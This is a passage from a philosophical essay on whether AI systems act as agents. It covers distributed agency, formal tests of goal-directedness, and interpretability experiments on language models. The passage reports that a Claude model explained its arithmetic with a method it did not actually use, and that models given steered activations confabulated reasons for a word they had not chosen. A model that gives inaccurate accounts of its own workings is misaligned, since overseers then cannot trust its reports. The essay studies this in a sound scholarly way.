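Barandiaran and Almendros's main example is writing. Even with pen and paper, writers work out some of their thoughts as they write. The words on the page suggest the next ones, and writers sometimes reread what they have written and decide that it isn't what they meant. Unlike paper, a language model that completes sentences as someone types contributes text of its own, and it adapts to her earlier documents, her style and the words she has just written. Barandiaran and Almendros say that she may then find text on the screen that feels like hers although she did not write it. In the usual examples of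 an extended mind, such as someone who relies on a notebook, the person does nearly all the organising. Here the model may predict what she is about to write and supply it before she does.

Suppose the potter writes to the engineer herself. She types "I wonder whether you", vaguely meaning to ask if he could repair the kiln. The program suggests "would sell me the part", and she accepts because it sounds right. She started the letter and could have deleted the suggestion, but her aim of buying the part came partly from the program. Under the standard theory, the request can still be her intentional action, since she need not have formed the intention unaided.

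A friend reading over her shoulder could have made the same suggestion, but if Barandiaran and Almendros are right, the program's suggestions mix with her own thinking more closely and continuously than a friend's would. They support this mainly by describing what writing is like. One test would be to give similar writers the same task and steer the program's suggestions towards buying for some and towards repair for others. If the requests in the finished letters followed the suggestions, the program would have influenced what people asked for and not just how they phrased it. Even then, Barandiaran and Almendros would not count the model as a second agent.

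### Losing the initiator

Critics of distributed agency worry that it leaves no way to identify who or what initiated an action. If everything that affects an outcome counts as acting, then the timer started the letter as much as the assistant did, and a company whose product causes harm can blame the whole arrangement.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman accepted that people and machines shape one another but denied that they do so in the same way. In the 1980s, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, she filmed pairs of people using a photocopier with a built-in help program. The users tried to make sense of everything on the display, but the machine registered only a few of their actions, such as pressing a button, and often could not detect that they had misunderstood an instruction. They took the next message as a reply to what they had done, when it was a reply only to the button press.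 Modern chatbots take in far more of what people say, so this gap is narrower. Her example still shows that simply calling both people and machines actors leaves out differences in how much each registers of what the other does.

Tollon reports that Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman distinguished three roles that "agency" can refer to in an artificial system: having effects, acting on someone's behalf, and being autonomous. Latour's definition covers only the first. Engineers call a system autonomous if it operates without much human control, while in ethics autonomy is a kind of self-government that has traditionally grounded moral responsibility. The potter's assistant has effects, writes on her behalf and runs while she sleeps, but none of this makes it autonomous in the ethical sense.

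Defenders of graded accounts, such as Rammert, can reply that the timer and the assistant both took part in producing the letter, but only the assistant had alternatives. This narrows the candidates, but not always to one, since an airline, a pilot and an autopilot all select among options. Brey (2014) draws a firmer line, arguing that artefacts can play moral roles but only humans are moral agents. Hanson argues instead that if people and things act together, they may also be jointly responsible. He contrasts this with moral individualism, the view that only human individuals act and so only they can be responsible. Joint responsibility takes the whole arrangement into account, but it does not settle whether the potter should complain to the developer or change her own instructions.

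List replies that a group can be responsible in addition to its members, who are not excused. He cites the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the blame assigned to individuals seemed far too small for the harm. List would have held the company responsible as well. Individuals are still responsible for their part in carrying out an act, authorising it or designing the system behind it. In the potter's case, she authorised the assistant and the developer designed it, but no human did the sending.

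List holds that an agent is responsible only if it can make moral judgements and respond to them, has access to the relevant information and controls its choices. A network of programs could therefore initiate action without being a proper target for blame. List proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system meets these conditions or its legal representatives take on the responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that requiring AI to be moral is too onerous, and that transferring liability plausibly fills a gap in responsibility only where there is an independent justification for holding a group responsible.

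Networks with backups raise a further difficulty for any account based on making a difference. Suppose ten programs monitor the potter's mail, and each will write to the engineer unless another has already done so. If the one that writes had been missing, another would have sent much the same letter a moment later, so its presence made almost no difference to whether the engineer received one. By Latour's definition, it barely counts as an actor in that outcome, even though it sent the letter. A group account can say that the network made the difference, since there would have been no letter if none of the ten programs had been there. But the network would count as an agent only if it met List's conditions, and ten programs following the same rule might not.

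## Formal tests for finding an agent

To decide whether ten mail programs that follow one rule are one agent, ten agents or none, people must first interpret the conditions for agency. Some researchers have tried to define agency, or one ingredient of it, so exactly that anyone with enough data about a system could compute the answer. Their tests depend on what the system does, and sometimes on what it would do if circumstances changed, but not on what it is made of or whether it is alive. Much of this work builds on philosophical proposals by Daniel Dennett and by Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders.

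### The intentional stance

Dennett approached agency by asking how we predict things. From what he called the physical stance, we predict an object's behaviour from its makeup and the laws of nature, as when we expect a dropped cup to fall. From the design stance, we rely on what a thing is for. We can predict that an alarm clock set to seven will ring at seven without knowing whether it contains springs or a chip. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants given those beliefs. Someone playing against a chess program cannot follow its calculations but can usually predict that it will take an undefended queen.

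For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts has beliefs and desires, although realists also require the right kind of inner state. The danger is that the strategy works on everything. Dennett gave the example of a lectern, which we could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but it adds nothing, because we already know that heavy furniture doesn't move by itself.

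The rule "it turns on the heating below 20°C" predicts a thermostat's behaviour just as well as saying that it wants the room at 20°C and believes the room is at 17°C. No such short rule predicts a chess program's moves, so the intentional stance, which treats a system as having beliefs and desires, is worth using there. People adopt this stance very readily, sometimes where it predicts nothing new, but Dennett judges it by how well it predicts, not by how natural it feels.

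This can make agency sound like a convenience for people who don't know enough physics. Dennett answered with a story about Martians who can predict every movement on Earth from the laws of nature alone. They watch a stockbroker order some shares and foresee each movement of his fingers. But unless they also see him as someone who wants the shares, they miss a real pattern in his behaviour, which is that he could have made the same purchase by telephone or by letter.

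Taking the intentional stance also lets us usefully predict that when the potter's assistant learns the part is out of production, it will try to get one from somewhere else. This prediction concerns which act the assistant selects, and does not explain why the assistant started running at 07:00 or who gave it its aim.

### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

Floridi and Sanders's broad definition of an agent includes earthquakes, but in a 2004 paper they proposed three criteria that narrow it. A system is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other. It is autonomous if it can change its state without responding directly to something outside it, a much weaker condition than autonomy in the ethical sense. It is adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

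They added that these criteria apply only at a level of abstraction, meaning a choice of which features of the system to observe. Donald Michie's machine for playing noughts and crosses, built from about three hundred matchboxes in the early 1960s, shows why that choice matters. Each box stood for a position in the game and held coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator drew a bead at random and made that move. When the machine won, he added beads of the colours it had used, and when it lost, he took some away.

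Someone who watches a single game sees fixed boxes and random draws, and nothing that adapts, while someone who watches a hundred games sees a player that improves. An observer who also knows the rule for adding and removing beads sees that this rule never changes, and may again deny that the machine adapts. Floridi and Sanders accepted that learning software in general can be an agent to an observer who records only its interactions with its environment, and a mere rule follower to one who reads the code.

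A conversational system is clearly interactive, but whether it meets the other two criteria depends on what the observer records. The autonomy criterion mainly concerns what triggers a change of state. In a record of whole messages, the system changes state only when a user writes to it, whereas a record of single tokens shows hundreds of changes after the user has stopped typing. Similarly, the system's rules for responding stay fixed if they consist of the weights alone, but change constantly if they include the growing transcript. None of the three criteria includes a goal, so a system can meet them all without its behaviour serving any aim.

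In a 2023 article on ChatGPT and similar models, Floridi described AI as agency without intelligence. He argued that engineers have separated the ability to complete a task from any need for intelligence. A dishwasher, for instance, cleans plates without understanding anything about them. Floridi has since defended the broader claim that very different kinds of system can have agency.

People impressed by language models may answer that success at so many unfamiliar tasks is itself intelligence. A follower of Davidson will object that a system that understands nothing has no beliefs to act on. Floridi's claim is therefore easier to defend for minimal agency than for intentional agency.

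### Changing what an act brings about

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or the probability of each possible action, for every situation the system may meet. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water as well as a plumber could, but it isn't an agent under this definition, because it would have been the same size even if the pipe had been wider, whereas a plumber would have fetched a larger plug.

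Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row, which can go left or right. Ice on the floor makes it slip the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. If the mouse sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it sets off to the left, its chance is 0.30. If someone moves most of the cheese to the left, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that knows this should go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side. If both things change at once, it should go right again.

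The causal diagram for this has two rows. The lower row shows what happens on one occasion. An arrow runs from D, the mouse's choice, to X, the square where it ends up, and another runs from X to U, whether it gets the cheese. The upper row contains the rule that governs each of these variables: the mouse's policy above D, the chance of slipping above X, and the odds of finding cheese in each square above U. An arrow runs from each rule down to the variable it governs. Two arrows within the upper row show that the mouse is an agent. They run to the mouse's policy from the chance of slipping and from the cheese odds, and they mean that the policy changes when either of the other two rules changes. For the rock, no such arrow runs from the width of the pipe to the size of the rock.

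An experimenter finds the arrows by changing one thing while holding everything else fixed and seeing what responds. She then cuts some of the connections to find the goal. If she makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to how slippery the floor is, so reaching a given square was only a means. Its response to the cheese odds does not depend on anything further downstream. But that response also disappears if the mouse's choice has no effect on where it goes, which shows that the mouse was adapting because of what its choice could bring about. The procedure therefore labels D a decision and U the thing the decision is for.

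Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram under certain assumptions, for example that every agent chooses the best available policy and knows about each change. When an assumption fails, the procedure can give the wrong result. In one of their examples, a human and a robot share exactly the same goal, and the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues treat this as an error and hope to correct it. The procedure merges the human and the robot only because it sorts decisions by the goal they serve. Two strangers can also share a goal, which weakens any support Rammert might see here for his hybrid constellations.

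### A thermostat and the potter's assistant

Suppose someone reverses a heating system so that switching it on cools the room. At 17°C the thermostat still switches the system on, and leaves it on as the room gets colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent, because it does not adapt to the change. If its designers had known about the reversal, however, they would have built it to switch the system on when the room was too warm. The thermostat and the process that created it do adapt when taken together, so this larger system is an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

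They treat reinforcement learning the same way. After training, a learned policy generally stays the same even if its actions start to have different effects, so the policy alone is usually not an agent. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

Kenton and colleagues don't discuss language models, but one can apply the same test to the potter's assistant. Suppose the mail program has two commands, one that sends a letter and one that saves it as a draft, and an engineer swaps their effects. If the assistant has no way to find out, it will keep using the old command and save its letters as drafts instead of sending them. This doesn't count against it, because a human secretary in that position would do the same. The test requires that the system be able to learn of the change.

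Suppose the engineer then adds a sentence about the swap to the description of the tools. If the assistant starts using the "save" command to send letters, and does so only when a letter needs to be sent, its behaviour depends on what the commands do. Kenton and colleagues remark that humans are easy to test because one can tell them about such a change in words. One can do the same with a language model, without retraining it.

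However, the assistant's weights are the same as before, so one could say that it follows the same policy and has merely received a different input. One could say this about the secretary too, if her policy is a rule that covers everything she might hear. Whether the assistant's policy has changed depends on where the sentence about the swap belongs in the diagram. It could belong in the lower row, as something the assistant observes on one occasion, or in the upper row, as a change to the rules. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) criticise the test on this point in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. *Discovering Agents* does not define what makes something a rule rather than an ordinary variable, and the procedure finds an agent in the mouse example only when the modeller has drawn the upper row.

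If the assistant ignores the sentence, the developer may notice the unsent letters and train a new version that handles the swapped commands. The assistant and its training process would then pass the test as a combined system, just as the thermostat and its designers do. This is arguably the system's own adaptation, since a mouse also learns about the ice through repeated trials that change its brain. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

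The comparison with the mouse holds only if the learning is part of the system. A robot vacuum that keeps learning in its owner's house adapts by itself. But when a company notices a fault, decides to fix it and releases a new model months later, people who were already agents do much of the adapting. A positive result for the combined system may therefore be no evidence about the assistant. The training process also wasn't running at 07:00, so although it can explain why the assistant tends to write such letters, it did not write this one.

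The test mainly examines how an act is selected, because it checks whether a system does one thing rather than another for the sake of the effects. Cutting connections can also show which aim an act serves. If the assistant stops looking for the part when it learns that the potter has bought a new kiln, it wanted the part only as a means to a further aim. The test cannot show who gave the assistant that further aim, though including the creation process raises the question. The test does not examine the trigger and reveals little about guidance, since it involves changes that the system knows about before it settles on a policy.

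### How much a goal improves prediction

Kenton's test gives a yes-or-no answer, but Dennett thought of agency as a matter of degree. MacDermott and colleagues follow Dennett. Their maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better we predict a system by supposing that it has a certain goal. In their example, a mouse can tell whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and there is no ice. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

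Someone who knows nothing about the mouse can only give each direction a probability of 0.5. MacDermott and colleagues score a prediction by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and worse ones score below 0. The uninformed prediction scores ln 0.5, about −0.69.

Now suppose that the mouse wants the cheese. This doesn't yet yield a probability, because a mouse can want cheese and still be clumsy. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success the mouse could have. For each level they take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. The best prediction for this mouse gives a probability of 0.8 to moving towards the cheese, and its average score is

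0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Supposing the goal improves the score by −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19, which is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible value for one choice between two options. The general formula is

MEG(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log (1/|D|) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, D is a decision, Pa_D is what the system can observe before making it, and |D| is the number of options. Each π* is the goal-seeking policy for one level of success. E_π is the average over the system's actual behavior.

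Random behaviour scores 0, and so does any behaviour towards a goal that the system cannot affect. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would score 0.69, because the position of the cheese predicts its movements as well as it would if the mouse always ran towards it. The maximum possible score rises with the number of decisions, since a longer task gives more chances to see whether the behaviour fits the goal. The score is therefore better understood as the amount of evidence for a goal than as the strength of a desire.

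MacDermott and colleagues had a program look for a goal square beside a cliff in a small simulated world. Its goal-directedness score was 2.4 when it acted at random 10 per cent of the time, and only 0.20 when it did so 50 per cent of the time. In a second experiment, the program always acted optimally, and they made the goal easier to reach by extending it from one square to four. The score fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies reach an easier goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the program was aiming for it.

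The measure has a serious weakness for language models. Any system without randomness gets the top score if goals can be defined by its own outputs, because one can always invent the goal of producing exactly those outputs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on the text it writes would not be very informative. One would have to score the potter's assistant on something else, such as whether spare parts arrive. But if the researcher doesn't think to measure what the system is really pursuing, its score will be misleadingly low.

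A similar problem affects simple devices. A garden sprinkler that comes on at seven every day behaves exactly as a system would if it wanted the lawn wet at seven and dry at other times. MEG can give it a perfect score for that goal because it compares the goal only with random behaviour, and the sprinkler isn't random. Laurent Orseau and colleagues had earlier proposed a comparison that fits Dennett's lectern better, asking whether a system looks more like an agent with a goal or a mere device. Kenton's test also correctly excludes the sprinkler, which would keep following its timer and flood the lawn if someone reversed its valve.

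MEG addresses how the act was selected, but it is poor at distinguishing means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a goal only through some intermediate step, the system will score at least as high for the step as for the goal. If the assistant's letters could keep the workshop running only by obtaining parts, its MEG for obtaining parts would be at least as high as its MEG for keeping the workshop running. Someone who looked only at the scores might conclude that the assistant cared about parts for their own sake. A high score also doesn't show whether the goal came from the potter, the developer or the system.

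### Language models that build towers

A low score might mean that a system isn't trying, or that it is trying and lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, attempted to separate these by asking how far language models use the abilities they have in pursuit of a goal that someone gives them. Their formula is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the model's abilities − random result)

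where each result is an average over many attempts. A model scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities and 0 if it does no better than chance, so a weak model can get a perfect score by doing its limited best.

The models worked in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10 per cent, so a careful builder would measure several times and take an average. Everitt and colleagues separately asked each model only to estimate a block's height, and used its errors to calculate how tall a tower it should be able to build. Suppose that random towers average 15 centimetres, that a model measures well enough to average 17, and that its actual towers average 16.4. Its goal-directedness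 is then (16.4 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.7.

Other tasks required the models to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, either by stating a plan or by carrying it out. While a model was building, the software replaced its chosen action with a random one 20 per cent of the time and inserted an irrelevant Wikipedia passage 20 per cent of the time. The hardest task combined measuring, planning and building.

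Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025 and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Even they seemed to fall somewhat short when gathering information, but the difference was too small to be certain. Models often took too few measurements. Most could estimate a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was one step in a larger task. Each model's score was fairly consistent across tasks, and motivational prompts helped only a little.

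Everitt and colleagues describe the shortfall as a lack of motivation or willingness. But doing several things in sequence may be a separate ability, which tests of each step alone would miss. They checked that the shortfall was not simply a result of longer texts, which are known to make models less accurate, but this rules out only one version of that explanation. The experiment also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the environment's replies. All eight models tested are now old, so their particular scores are a poor guide to current systems.

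The method is still useful for the question of initiation because it separates having a goal in the prompt from acting on it. It is relevant to selection, since a model that measures each block once has chosen to build when it could have measured again. It is also relevant to guidance, since in a further task the tower fell down partway through and the model could either give up or start again. But the experimenters always supplied the goal and the message that set the model going, so a model could score a perfect 1 on every task even if it had never started anything without instructions.

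### How much a system's own past predicts

In *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010), the neuroscientist Anil Seth measured autonomy by how much a system's own past helps to predict what it will do next, beyond what the past of its environment already predicts. This measure, G-autonomy, doesn't involve goals. It is based on the economist Clive Granger's proposal to test whether one series of measurements influences another by checking whether the first improves predictions of the second.

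*Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010), which Seth wrote with two colleagues, gives the formula. Let X be the system and Z its environment, and fit two equations to a record of both:

X_t = A · Z_past + ε_t

X_t = A′ · (X_past and Z_past together) + ε′_t

The first predicts the system's present state from the environment's past alone, and the second also uses the system's own past. A and A′ contain the weights that give the best predictions, and ε and ε′ are the errors that remain. For a single variable, the score is

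G-autonomy = ln (variance of ε / variance of ε′)

If the error variance is 1.0 when we use only the environment's past and falls to 0.5 when we add the system's own past, the score is ln(1.0 / 0.5) = ln 2, or about 0.69. If the system's past doesn't help, the two variances are equal and the score is ln 1 = 0. The perfect mouse's score involves the same logarithm as the first example only by coincidence.

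Seth applied the measure to a simulation of predators and prey and found that evolutionary adaptation increased autonomy. This fits the idea that an autonomous animal does more than react to its surroundings. But a system can score high without having adapted or even having a goal.

A clock can score high on this test, although it isn't trying to do anything and would go on turning if nobody needed to know the time. Imagine that someone records the height of the tip of a clock's minute hand every minute, along with the temperature and noise in the quiet cellar where it stands. The temperature and noise don't help to predict the height, so the error variance is 1.0 in suitable units. The last two heights predict the next one almost perfectly, and the variance falls to, say, 0.01. The clock then scores ln 100, or about 4.6, far more than the system that scored 0.69. A perfect clock would have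 no finite score, because the remaining error would be zero.

The score also depends on what counts as the environment. If a second, exactly synchronised clock hangs on the wall and the researcher includes it in Z, its past perfectly predicts the first clock's hand. The first clock's own past adds nothing, so its score drops to 0, although its mechanism hasn't changed. Seth and his colleagues note this effect of duplicates and recommend measuring the autonomy of the pair as a whole. The ten identical mail programs could raise the same problem, since each might appear to have no autonomy because the other nine predict its behaviour, even though the ten together have a good deal.

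Of the four questions, the one G-autonomy addresses is closest to what triggers an act. G-autonomy measures whether a system's activity follows from its own earlier states or from outside events, but it does this over a long series and cannot identify what set off a single act. The potter's assistant would score high for its daily start at 07:00, because the starts on previous days predict it. The letter to the engineer might score low, because the supplier's message best predicts it. The timer would then seem more autonomous than the letter-writing, although only the letter-writing involved alternatives. A low score is not evidence against action either, since an outside event can trigger an act that is still the agent's own.

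### Choosing a frame of reference

Each of these tests requires someone to decide in advance what belongs to the system and what to measure. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a frame of reference. They start from the three conditions that Barandiaran and his colleagues proposed, but split the last into having a goal and adapting in pursuit of it. A frame consists of four commitments about how to judge a system's boundary, the source of its actions, its goal and its adaptation.

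They illustrate the choice of boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, who may count the stick as part of herself when she feels her way with it and as an object when she examines it. In a program that learns, one could count the random number generator and the whole neural network as part of the agent, or only the network's last few layers. Someone who asks whether the assistant or chance selected the letter must likewise decide whether the random numbers used to pick tokens are part of the assistant.

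On the source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton's admission that the test's result depends on which variables the diagram includes. If the modeller leaves out the real decision but includes its effects, the procedure labels those effects as decisions. It can also count one agent or two in the same learning program, depending on how finely the diagram divides the program.

Goals are also difficult to identify from behaviour. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C behaves as if it wanted that temperature, and a rock rolling downhill behaves as if it wanted to reach the bottom. Research on inferring goals has shown that a goal under which all outcomes are equally good is consistent with anything a system does. Separating meaningful goals from trivial ones therefore requires an extra principle, such as a preference for simple goals or Dennett's requirement that the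 goal be useful for prediction. For adaptation, one can treat every change in a system's output as adapting, or treat the system as a fixed rule that always gives the same output for the same input. The same choice arose when the assistant read the sentence about the swapped commands.

Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument for their thesis and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. Part of their argument seems to assume that an observer must choose an agent's boundary. Barandiaran and his colleagues deny this, because on their account an agent sets its own boundary. Abel and colleagues could answer that someone must still decide how much self-maintenance is enough. But some boundaries are better than others even if that threshold is vague, and no sensible threshold would put the boundary through the middle of a bacterium.

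Their claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary is also stronger than the claim that agency depends on a frame. A passenger walking along a moving train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track. Each speed has a correct value, and the purpose of the question usually determines which one is relevant. In the same way, the purpose of asking about the letter can help determine the frame. Someone who wants to prevent such letters needs a frame that includes the things she can change, such as the instruction, the tools and the weights. Someone who wants to know whether the assistant wrote by itself should leave the developer out of the system, or the developer's work will count as the assistant's own.

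This means no test can discover whether adaptation through retraining belongs to the system, because whoever draws the diagram decides that by putting the training process inside or outside the boundary. A test can still establish whether the result holds when the boundary is drawn differently. If the assistant adapts to the swapped commands only when the developer is inside the boundary, the developer was essential. If it also adapts with the developer outside, after reading one sentence about the swap, it needed nothing further from the developer to choose the right command.

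## Experiments on what happens inside a model before it acts

Formal tests assess a system by what it does or would do. According to the standard theory of action, though, an act also depends on a prior intention, which settles what the agent will do and then guides the act. If that is right, a researcher who can record and interfere with a system's workings should be able to find a state that plays this role. Neuroscientists looked for such a state in people decades before anyone could look inside a language model, and their results show how easily the search can mislead.

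### The half-second before a movement

In 1983 the physiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked five volunteers to flex a hand whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot circle a clock face about every two and a half seconds. After each movement, the volunteers reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes voluntary movements. When the volunteers said their movements were spontaneous, the build-up began roughly 550 milliseconds before the movement, and the urge about 200 milliseconds before. Libet concluded that the brain starts a voluntary act before the person is aware of wanting to perform it, though he thought people could still veto the act in the remaining time.

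The readiness potential is too faint to see in a single recording, so Libet's team aligned the recordings at the moment of movement and averaged forty at a time. This method leaves out every occasion when activity built up but no movement followed. The average therefore cannot show that the start of the build-up determined whether a movement would follow.

In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene offered another explanation of the build-up. They modelled the activity x that leads to a movement as changing a little at each time step Δt:

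change in x = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

I is a weak, constant push from having agreed to move at some point, and k is the rate at which activity leaks away. The last term is noise, where ξ is a random number and c sets the size of the fluctuations. A movement follows when x reaches a threshold. The push alone would raise x to I/k, which is below the threshold, and hold it there. Reaching the threshold takes a run of upward fluctuations, so chance largely determines when the movement happens. Activity has usually been climbing just before it crosses the threshold, so averaging the activity before many crossings produces a smooth rise like the readiness potential, even if nothing at the start of the rise determined that a movement would follow.

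They also interrupted waiting volunteers with clicks at unpredictable times and asked them to move as soon as they heard one. Before the fastest responses, the scalp signal had already been drifting in the direction of the readiness potential. The volunteers could not have been preparing for a click they could not predict, so the drift had probably left them near the threshold by chance.

If Schurger and his colleagues are right, Libet did not find an unconscious decision half a second before the movement, but this does not show that the volunteers consciously started their movements. Both experiments timed a movement that the volunteers had already agreed to make, and neither recorded them agreeing. A defender of the standard theory can say that the agreement was the intention and that a fluctuation only fixed the moment, much as someone who means to leave a party after ten may get up when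 a song happens to end. Chisholm would still ask whether the person caused the threshold crossing, which a recording cannot show.

### Reading and changing a model's states

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at every layer for each token it processes. Researchers who have the model's weights can record every activation, whereas scalp electrodes show neuroscientists only a blurred sum of brain activity. Researchers can also run the same text again and change a few chosen activations to see how the output changes.

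This makes it possible to separate three claims about an internal state. The first is that the state predicts an act. The second is that it causes the act, so that changing the state changes what the model does. The third is that it is a commitment in Bratman's sense, which persists, excludes rival options and gives way when there is good reason to reconsider.

### Planning a rhyme

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because a language model writes one token at a time, one might expect it to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

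To find out when the model first represented the word "rabbit", the researchers built a more readable stand-in that breaks the model's activations down into features. A feature is a pattern that tends to appear with something recognisable, such as a word or a sound. They traced which features had contributed to the last word and found some at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also contributed to the choice of "like" earlier in the second line, which sets up a comparison with a rabbit.

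When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. Suppressing the features for both words and strengthening those for "green" changed the likely last word only when done at the line break token. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the added word 70 per cent of the time. It often restructured the whole line to fit that word. For example, a line about a peaceful night became one about a lone white rabbit on a path.

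The planned word therefore predicts the last word of the line and helps to cause it, at least in the poems where the researchers found a planned word. These were only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some plans, or the model may sometimes write a line without planning its last word. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the Claude study as qualitative and proposes much simpler ways to measure planning, which it applies to rhyming and question answering.

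The "green" poems are evidence against calling the planned word a commitment. In one, the first line ended in "light", and with the "green" features added, the second ended in "verdant green". Someone who intends to write a rhyming couplet chooses a word because it rhymes, and drops it on noticing that it doesn't. The model kept "green" even though it didn't rhyme. Perhaps the artificial push was strong enough to override any check for rhyme, in which case the poems do not show that the model lacks one. A fairer test would give the model a reason to change the word, such as an instruction halfway through the line to end on a different sound, and see whether it did.

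The same team compared the model's workings with its own account of them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. That is a correct way to do the sum, but it isn't what the model did, and an observer who had seen only the question and the answer could have given the same explanation.

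### Asking a model whether it meant what it said

When the potter asks her assistant why it wrote to the engineer, its answer may come entirely from the written record of the run. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published October 2025) tests whether anything else can inform such an answer.

In this test, the model reads an unrelated sentence, such as one about a crooked painting, and a request to say what word comes to mind. Instead of letting the model reply, the experimenter writes a random word, such as "bread", in place of its reply, so that the transcript looks as if the model said it. The experimenter then asks whether the model meant to say that or it was an accident. Models typically answer, correctly, that it was an accident.

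A model could tell that "bread" was not its own word by rereading the sentence and noticing that bread has nothing to do with paintings, or by comparing the word with what it had been about to say. To distinguish between these, Lindsey left the transcript unchanged and altered the model's activations on the sentence, before the point where "bread" appears. He added a pattern that represents bread, which he obtained by recording the model's activations on a request to talk about bread and subtracting the average for a hundred other words. The model then became more likely to claim the word as its own, and made up a reason why it had come to mind.

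Lindsey ran the test on 50 pairs, each made up of a sentence and a word, and counted how often the model denied having meant the word. Denials fell most in Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4, and by less in many of the other Claude models. The drop was larger than any produced by a pattern for an unrelated word. Adding the bread pattern after the reply, on the question about whether the model had meant the word, had no similar effect. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, because the pattern could have made it misread the sentence as being about bread.

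This is some evidence that a model's answer about what it meant can depend on an earlier internal state and not only on the transcript. But the state affected only the answer. The experimenter typed "bread" every time, so the models were claiming to have meant a word they had not selected. People can make the same mistake. In a 1999 experiment by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, volunteers moved a cursor jointly with a partner who secretly controlled where it stopped. Volunteers who heard the name of an object shortly before the cursor stopped on it were more inclined to say they had meant to stop there.

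Even the limited ability that Lindsey found is unreliable. In a separate test, he told models that he might plant a thought in their activations and asked whether they noticed one. When he planted it at the most effective layer and strength, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 noticed the thought and named it correctly about 20 per cent of the time. They essentially never reported a thought when he had planted none. Lindsey stresses that nothing in training or ordinary use resembles this interference, and that the results may depend on how he worded the prompts. The mechanism behind the bread result could also be shallow, since a component that compares each word of a reply with what the model had predicted would be enough to explain it.

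Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the planted-thought test on large open models, whose weights anyone can download. These models could detect that something odd had happened even when they could not reliably say what. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". The bread test seems to need more than this kind of detection, since its result depended on which word's pattern Lindsey added. The two abilities may well be separate, because the layer that worked best for detecting planted thoughts was not effective in the bread test.

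### A topic settled before the first word

The message "Tell me a story" doesn't specify what the story should be about, so something else must determine the topic. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models trained only to predict text stay uncertain about the topic of a reply to an open-ended prompt until they start writing. Models trained further as assistants largely settle the topic before the first token.

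They measured a model's uncertainty about its next token by its entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of each possible token. The result is 0 if the model is certain and 0.69 if it is evenly divided between two tokens. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, the median was 0.02 when it was writing its own replies. That is about what one would get if it gave one token a probability of 99.7 per cent. On ordinary web text the median was 1.74, roughly the uncertainty of an even choice among six tokens.

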